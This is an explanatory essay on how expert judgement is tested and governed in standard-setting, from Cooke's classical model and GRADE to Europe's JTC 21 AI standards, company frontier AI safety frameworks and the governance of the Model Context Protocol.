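Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts who make estimates that a prize contest can't check, such as how often a new kind of dam will fail over the next century. In his "classical model", which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), organisers ask the experts questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do, or soon will.

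For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Out of 20 true answers, roughly one should fall below her lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest if she is well calibrated.

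The model measures how far the actual shares, s, differ from the expected shares, p, over N questions:

discrepancy = 2N Σ s ln(s/p)

A standard statistical table converts the discrepancy into an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise look accurate by making every range very wide. The model multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

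In this invented example, the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | Answers below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 53% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 47% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside C's ranges. Suppose the committee asks for the probability that more than 1 in 1,000 boilers of a new design will burst each year. A says 20%, B says 30% and C says 1%. Weighting the three equally gives 17%, while the performance weights give about 25%.

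### Does the weighting help?

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, on a measure that combines accuracy and information. If neither method were better, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

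Performance weighting's advantage came from its narrower ranges. On the questions held back, it was less well calibrated than equal weighting but about twice as informative. A standards body that mainly wants to avoid understating a risk might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi later studied single best estimates, using data from about 530 experts. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved the estimates by 46% compared with averaging their middle numbers. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which a committee could do without scoring anyone.

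Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was more sceptical. In 2008, he re-examined 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weights did better in nine. That could easily be chance, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time. Cooke replied that this test was biased against his method. More tests by other people would be valuable, because Cooke has co-written much of the evidence in the method's favour.

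Choosing the test questions is a harder problem. An engineer who knows how often existing boilers burst may be no better than anyone else at predicting how often a new design will. Weighting experts by their scores also doesn't correct errors that the best scorers share, and it can give nearly all the weight to one or two people.

### How medicine separates evidence from advice

Panels that write medical guidelines seldom score their members, but many grade the evidence they use. With GRADE, a system that researchers began developing in 2000, panels rate their confidence in each estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Panels lower the rating for problems such as poorly run trials, conflicting results or small samples, and can raise it if, for example,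 the effect is very large.

The panel then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or weak, considering harms, costs and what patients want. The strength of the recommendation can therefore differ from the strength of the evidence. The panel may strongly recommend a treatment for a deadly emergency on thin evidence, because patients would probably die without it. It may only weakly recommend a drug backed by excellent evidence if the benefit is small and many patients would dislike taking it. A boiler committee could likewise publish how often it expects boilers to burst and how sure it is, and then explain why it chose a particular limit.

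Panels don't always base strong recommendations on strong evidence. In a 2014 study, Paul Alexander and colleagues examined 456 recommendations by the World Health Organization. Of the 289 strong ones, 160 rested on evidence rated as low or very low confidence. Some of these were probably justified as emergencies, but it's unlikely that more than half were. Because the recommendations are labelled by strength and by confidence in the evidence, outsiders can at least count such cases.

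The grades may not be well calibrated either. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) gave professional reviewers 160 sets of evidence, many of which lacked evidence that became available later, and checked whether the grades predicted which estimates would hold up. The grades did little better than guessing, scoring 0.56 to 0.58 when guessing would score 0.5. High-rated estimates changed more often than experts expected, and low-rated ones changed less often.

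Medicine also has stricter rules about money than most standards bodies. In 2011, the American Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts of interest be a minority of a guideline panel, that its chairs have no conflicts, and that funders have no part in writing the guideline. These recommendations go further than ANSI's one-third limit because they apply to each member's own ties rather than the member's category.

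It is less clear how much conflict-of-interest rules change the advice. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) combined four studies of 86 clinical guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 26% more likely to favour the product being assessed, but the data were compatible with anything from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. Excluding specialists with conflicts may leave a panel without people who know a treatment well, so some panels let them present evidence but not vote.

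### When the facts arrive in time

Each of these methods needs a measurable outcome, such as two computers exchanging data, a secret key appearing on a laptop, or a known answer falling outside an expert's range. Rare accidents are much harder to use. In the earlier boiler example, the standard is meant to limit the chance of bursting to 1 in 10,000 a year, but the true figure is 1 in 1,250. With 1,000 boilers in use instead of 50,000, the chance of a year without explosions is 90% if the standard meets its target and 45% at the true rate, so a safe first year would give the committee very little evidence that the standard works.

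The feedback also has to come early enough to change the standard. An interoperability test can find an error in an afternoon, and researchers broke SIKE before NIST had standardised it. Post-implementation reviews of accounting standards can take most of a decade, by which time companies have built their systems around the rules. When the outcome takes that long, a committee can test itself on related questions with quicker answers, but the value of that test depends on how closely those questions resemble the original one.

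Finally, people outside the committee need a reason to look for mistakes and enough access to find them. Beullens notes that research on attacking Rainbow seemed to settle down after 2008 and revived only when Rainbow entered NIST's competition. The quiet years may have reflected a lack of interest rather than the scheme's security. Cost can also keep people away. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for its current random-number standard, which is minor for a company but enough to discourage a student who might have found a flaw.

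## Who is writing Europe's AI standards?

Software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid has no long record of failures to learn from, so people who write safety standards for it rely heavily on judgement. In the European Union, a committee called JTC 21 is mainly responsible for this work. Its standards can carry legal weight, but it does not publish a list of its members, and two attempts to count them differ on whether industry has a majority.

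### What the AI Act leaves open

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces, courts and critical infrastructure. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, and make the systems accurate, secure and open to human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, the risk that remains after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how often a hiring tool may reject a qualified applicant by mistake, or how much more often it may do so to women than to men.

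Legislators left such details to harmonised standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two organisations had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission left out ETSI, the third recognised European standards body. According to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU reportedly thought that American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there.

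A company may ignore a harmonised standard and demonstrate compliance another way. But once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so many will follow the standard and declare that they have done so. In practice there may be no other way to show compliance, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The letter cites a 2024 court ruling that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", even though private organisations write them.

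Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, for instance whether a toy burns easily. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) argued that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to decide what these rights require. Engineers can measure how often a hiring tool treats two groups differently, but deciding how much difference to tolerate is partly a moral choice.

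### From request to citation

EN 18286, a standard on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI, has been through the whole process:

| Stage | Who decides | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, amended in 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, after comments from anyone interested | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
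| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | European Commission | Applicable from 14 October 2026 |

JTC 21's experts write the drafts in working groups. During the enquiry, anyone can send comments through a national body. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and a consumer association, could also comment on this draft, but only countries could vote. The date of the formal vote comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

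The Commission sends officials to JTC 21's meetings to explain the law, but they don't vote or draft. It reviews each finished standard before citing it. The checklist for this review, which the Commission described in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, requires a standard to fit the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that other people can reproduce. The Commission used to hire the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess standards, but the firm has its own people in JTC 21, and the Commission now uses its own staff for the AI standards. A dozen officials rehearsed the review in February 2025 and found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

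This review should catch a standard that overlooks a legal duty. It is less likely to catch a test that too many dangerous systems can pass, because the Commission has no power over the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. If a standard fails the review, the Commission can consider writing its own "common specifications".

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection that it does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it judges an objection to a standard it has already approved. An engineer or a charity that finds a problem at this stage has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

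### An international standard that did not fit

JTC 21 could have started from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations should manage AI that ISO and the IEC published in 2023. Some members wanted to use it to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had pointed out that European standards could build on international ones, which saves time and spares companies from following different rules in each market.

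The Commission found the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, mainly because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants a year. The company puts the chance of losing a lawsuit at 1% and the cost at €1 million, so its expected loss is €10,000. A manager who considers only the company's risk could therefore decide against a €50,000 repair. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues.

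JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, gave another reason, that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes while the Act covers products. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the push to use the standard came from the United States and large technology companies. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard at ISO and the IEC was also the editor for the corresponding work in JTC 21. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary, which led to EN 18286.

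This is weak evidence of capture at ISO and the IEC. Their experts wrote a general standard for organisations anywhere, before the EU had adopted the Act, so a mismatch with European law does not mean they made a mistake. But the expert said nobody there had challenged the definition of risk until JTC 21 read it alongside the Act, which would be consistent with committee members sharing an outlook.

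JTC 21 may import similar assumptions from other international texts. More than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international standards, and six of the seven worked for companies.

### Two counts of one committee

To find out who belonged to JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were members or whom others described as members. It found 143, including 54 from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, and more than half for European ones.

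The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| Method | Searched public profiles and posts | Asked the experts themselves |
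| People counted | 143 | Not stated by the Commission |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Less than half, by implication |
| Civil society | 9% | No separate figure |
| Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents | At most 45% | More than half |

The two counts could describe almost the same committee, because the word "independents" may explain much of the gap between them. Someone who runs a one-person consultancy might honestly call herself independent, even if most of her income comes from an AI company. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants together with companies. If seven of its 24 consultants had called themselves independent, and everyone it placed outside companies and consultancies fits one of the Commission's four groups, the non-industry share would rise from 45% to just over half.

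Both methods also miss people. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If it had exactly 200, and all 143 people in the search were members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on the other 57. A consultant looking for clients probably has more reason than a civil servant to advertise membership, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online.

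The questionnaire has the same weakness if some groups were more likely to answer. Suppose 110 of 200 committee experts came from companies and consultancies, and 40% of them replied, while 60% of the other 90 did. The other experts would then make up 55% of the replies but 45% of the committee. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives no response rate.

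The Commission's position has changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Thirteen months later, it cited the questionnaire, while telling the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics. The membership may have changed, or the Commission may have been using different categories.

The official list of members shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not their employer. A Microsoft employee appointed by the Irish body appears as an Irish expert. Without knowing who employs the experts, nobody can limit each interest category's share of members the way American standards bodies do. Even a list of employers would not reveal consultants' clients.

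### Seven hands and one manager

The most serious allegation about JTC 21 is that people from seven countries who seemed to have reached a consensus "all have the same line manager". It comes from an expert with long experience of AI standards, who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory and described these people raising their hands at the same time and expressing very similar opinions.

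The expert did not publicly identify the company, the meeting or the date, so this remains one person's uncorroborated account. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a milder account under her own name. She said a company's expert would sometimes defend a comment by a colleague representing another country. This can be legitimate, since a company may join the national body in any country where it has an office. Sources also told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies paid consultants to take part in countries where the companies had no office.

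If the allegation is true, the seven experts gave the committee little more than one independent judgement. A chair who knew only their countries could not have detected this. It would still matter whether their manager had told them what to say, because colleagues who work on the same problems can agree without being told to.

### Where the votes are

National bodies vote on JTC 21's draft standards, so the number of experts in JTC 21 matters less than it may seem. Each body forms its position in a national committee, and a few publish their committee's members. These lists give more reliable figures than a LinkedIn search.

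By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry made up more than half of the French committee, civil society 4% and academics 18%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. These figures cover only three countries and don't show how the committees voted.

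Membership can also overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee said about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed, but usually has plenty of time beforehand to help shape it.

The public enquiry is supposed to bring in everyone else. Røise (2026) reported in *Roper varsko om viktig høring* that Norway's standards body was appealing for comments on AI standards in June 2026, but Norwegian technology circles were quiet. Companies waiting to see how the rules turn out may not realise they could still help write them.

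### Paying for the other side

EU law gives four groups a right to take part in European standardisation and some money to do it. The Commission's average annual grants are:

| Organisation | Represents | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

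These grants total about €4.2 million and cover all of the groups' standards work, from toys to building materials, so only part of the money goes to AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the groups' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant may cover what a group spends now but not be enough to send someone to every meeting. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation said combining her members' feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit participant said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

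The groups have gained some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects in the Commission's request. ANEC has experts in every working group, and a trade union representative has chaired the inclusiveness task group from the start. ECOS receives more than twice as much funding as the trade unions but, according to the Commission, mostly monitors the AI work. None of the four can vote on a standard, so the national bodies can still reject a good argument that one of them makes in a working group.

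### Finishing the late drafts

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but the work fell behind. That October, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC assigned six delayed drafts to small groups of experts already active in JTC 21. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported this as one of two decisions meant to help the committee deliver the standards.

A small group of experts may lose less variety than its size suggests, because experts who think alike add little to one another's judgement. But people who have spent years on the same committee may think more alike than the wider membership does, and the most active experts are likely to be those whose employers pay for their time. On the other hand, a newcomer would have needed months to learn the drafts, and companies were already waiting for the finished standards.

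The board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive result. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The organisations described the measure as "exceptional and temporary".

Skipping the vote could harm safety. Suppose an expert points out during the enquiry that a test for bias misses a common kind of error. If enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with the flaw. Companies could then rely on the test until a new edition came out, unless the Commission noticed the problem in its own review. The IETF's rules would require an answer to the objection before publication. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 suggests that it had a formal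 vote after all.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's timetable (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*). With more time before the obligations apply, the case for leaving known problems to a second edition is weaker than when the board made its decision.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to name the experts' employers, require consultants to disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and do more to balance the interests on the committee.

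That January, the European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought this was hard to reconcile with a court ruling that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring". In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content was the standards bodies' job.

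The Commission gave several reasons for keeping the committee's records closed. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the court ruling that gave the public access to harmonised standards does not apply to drafts or minutes. But by the time a draft is cited, it is too late for an outsider to influence the text. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public should have access to documents from the drafting process.

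The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That need justifies admitting company employees, but not hiding who employs them. The IETF lets company engineers take part and keeps its mailing lists public.

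The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the ban without these exceptions. But the minutes are not public, and one participant told the group that the rules were so broad that they could not discuss who was on the committee.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and was working to involve civil society. She also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open. The inquiry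 was about the Commission's conduct, so her decision does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21.

CEN and CENELEC could largely show who is writing Europe's AI standards without naming any individual. For each working group, they could publish how many of the experts each parent company employs and which industries pay the consultants. This would probably not reduce sales of the finished standard, because it would reveal nothing about the text of a draft.

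## How small and connected is the group shaping frontier AI safety standards?

JTC 21's standards cover uses of AI such as hiring and running a power grid. No single committee writes safety standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build these models write much of the detail themselves, and governments and standards bodies have begun to build on it. This is how the main sources compared in late 2026:

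| Source | Who drafts | Who may object | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company's staff | Nobody has a formal right to | The framework, and usually some account of changes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff of the forum and its member companies | Members | Reports and briefs |
| EU code of practice | 13 independent experts | Companies, academics and civil society could comment on drafts | The drafts and the final code |
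| NIST's AI centre | Government staff | Anyone may comment on public drafts | Draft and final guidance, and some test results until 2026 |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Experts nominated by national bodies | National bodies, by comment and vote | Finished standards, for a fee |

### Rules that companies write for themselves

In a safety framework, a company explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if a model has them. Outsiders can criticise a framework, but the company does not have to respond.

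Twelve developers have published frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions to see whether readers could learn what had changed from the companies' own accounts. Eight of the revisions came with such an account. In those eight, 64% of the significant changes were either missing from the account (30%) or covered only by a mention of a general class of changes.

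Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, so weakenings were just under half of all changes. But accounts of the changes were less likely to identify a weakening than a strengthening. For example, Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that "substantially" accelerates AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. A later version dropped the number, which an outsider could have checked more easily than "substantially", but the announcement described the thresholds as sharper.

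AI models did most of the coding in this study, and no one but Zhu checked it independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write the announcements may simply be more interested in what they have added.

These documents now have legal weight. When a large developer changes its framework, California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code must send each update to the European Commission's AI Office, with an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Neither rule gives outsiders a say in the content.

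The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier AI safety frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, seldom include explicit numerical limits on risk. Without a stated rate of harm, nobody can tell whether a framework is calibrated. The report also notes that external audits are not standardised and that companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

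The companies discuss common methods in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but it has no equivalent of the IETF's public "last call".

In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of each company's board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills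 and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An auditor needs something to check a company against, and the most detailed texts available are the companies' own frameworks.

### What governments and standards bodies add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that formal standardisation was too slow for the Act's timetable. The AI Office instead appointed 13 independent experts, who published several drafts and took comments from about a thousand participants.

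This process was more open than JTC 21's, because the drafts and the drafters' names were public. Companies still had considerable influence. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a June 2025 article in which Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that American firms were weakening the code. Companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, so the drafters had a reason to keep the text acceptable to companies.

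In the United States, NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Two former officials later said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that this reporting could lead the centre to soften its findings, while supporters think it could bring more money and attention.

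The centre still makes some of its work public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) contains draft advice on measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves what a person can do, and the centre invited comments on it until 22 February. Outsiders can therefore criticise the method, but they also need test results to see how well it works.

The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the order behind it asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. The White House had still not published the framework's text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so nobody outside the process could object to its contents.

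NIST's centre also started an initiative on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code. NIST promised in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* to support "industry-led" standards and to collect views through written requests and listening sessions. Anyone can contribute, but companies are to lead the drafting. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, follows the national voting rules described earlier. It had not written a standard specifically for agents by October 2026, though much of its work is relevant to them.

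### Eight companies and a protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an AI agent calls an outside program, for example to search a database. It is not a safety standard, because it doesn't set limits on dangerous capabilities or estimate the chance of harm. But many of the companies that write safety frameworks also govern MCP, so it is useful evidence of how they share power when writing a standard together.

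Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compared the Agentic AI Foundation with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and found that a few companies and their employees hold most of the authority.

The foundation's rules allow at most eight "platinum" members. The eight are Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members, the next tier, share one board seat and have none on the committee. Silver and associate members have no seats on either.

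The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 146 members in February, so about 5% of the members held eight of the nine board seats. For the first three years, each platinum member that contributed a project (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can also veto changes to the charter.

MCP has its own hierarchy within the foundation. Two lead maintainers have the final say for life, unless they step down, and only they can propose changes to how the project is run. Six core maintainers rank below them. All of these maintainers work for the foundation's eight platinum members. Three also sit on the foundation's technical committee, and one of those three is on the foundation's board as well.

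At the IETF, a randomly chosen committee fills the leadership posts for fixed terms. Twenty eligible participants can petition to remove a leader, and a second randomly chosen committee decides by a three-quarters vote. Bucknall and colleagues found no comparable way for the wider community to remove the leaders of MCP or the foundation.

However, they do not treat the IETF as a model of democracy. They cite counts of who writes its drafts, and critics who complain of company influence and a confrontational culture. They also do not claim that anyone has abused the power they found at the foundation.

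Concentrating authority in a small group may help a young protocol stay coherent, and the group can impose a security fix quickly. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed launch commands from a settings file to the operating system without checking them, so anyone who could alter the file could run a program of their choice. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy and that application developers are responsible for adding safeguards. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing tool server launched this way from starting. Anthropic's position is defensible, but the case shows that a small group may also decide against a fix, and users who disagree have no independent body to appeal to.

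Dissatisfied users could copy MCP and develop their own version, but many of the companies they would need already support the original. Other Linux Foundation projects show that the foundation could have shared power more widely. PyTorch, which makes software for building AI models, gives lower tiers more seats and lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove the lead maintainer.

The Agentic AI Foundation is more open to observers than you would expect from its voting rules. It records its technical committee's meetings and lets anyone attend, so outsiders can see which companies are represented. JTC 21 does not let outsiders see this.

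### Measuring who works with whom

Researchers have measured some of the ties among people who study AI safety, but not among those who draft the standards. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers into safety (problems such as keeping powerful systems under control) and ethics (problems such as bias), then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

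About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Part of this result comes from the method, which classifies people by the papers they write. If Ana has written only safety papers and Ben only ethics papers, they cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have changed how at least one of them was classified. The 83% therefore overstates how much people avoid working with the other field.

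Links between safety and ethics researchers also seem to depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. Most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so the divide between the fields adds only about five percentage points.

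The study also counted 9,634 people who had written only safety papers, most of whom had written just one, which suggests that the field is not tiny. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) likewise found research on a much broader range of risks than human extinction. But neither study identifies who wrote the frameworks or advised on them, so the group of drafters could still be small.

### Careers, funders and friends

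The evidence on careers is mostly individual cases. In 2016, six researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's technical agenda. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt later co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that studies and tests AI models. Paul Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became the evaluator METR, and later led AI safety work at NIST's centre.

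Some of the same people have also worked on several of the field's main documents. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Daniel Privitera, one of its lead writers, were among the 13 experts who drafted the EU's code. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organisation, was another. He was the lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which Zhu says anticipated the companies' frameworks. His co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

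Organizations in the field also share funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has supported GovAI, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote about the "if-then" commitments that the frameworks are based on. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Co-authorship can suggest closer ties than exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for outsiders to audit AI companies. It lists 28 affiliations, including METR, Apollo Research, GovAI and Epoch AI, but also universities and UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company. Some contributors may only have reviewed a section. Current affiliations can also hide ties. No frontier developer appears on the list, but Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024.

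These examples show that ties exist, but not how common they are. Anyone who starts with prominent people will find connections, and would probably find them among aircraft engineers too. A proper count would need a list of everyone who drafted each document, with their past employers and funders, and a similar list from another field for comparison.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a sociological study by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that the community's close-knit networks rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a relatively small group has a large influence on policy. They saw a risk that members of this group would come to think alike. This kind of research can explain how an assumption spreads, but it doesn't measure how often such assumptions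 are wrong.

### Do these ties narrow judgement?

One concern is that evaluators who learned their methods from one another are likely to make the same errors. They may also hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work or where they hope to work next. A shared funder can have a similar effect without giving any instructions, because people learn which proposals tend to get money.

The frameworks' common design may reflect the shared background of the people who wrote them. Most of the frameworks name dangerous capabilities and describe tests for them, whereas people trained in nuclear safety might have started by asking what annual probability of a disaster is acceptable. But the design could also result from a lack of data for estimating such a probability, or from companies' commercial interest in avoiding a limit they might exceed.

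Few people have the necessary expertise, as defenders of the current arrangement point out, and excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company would remove many who know how the models behave. But expertise is scarce partly because the companies decide who gets enough access to test an unreleased model. If they gave more outsiders that access, more people could gain the experience.

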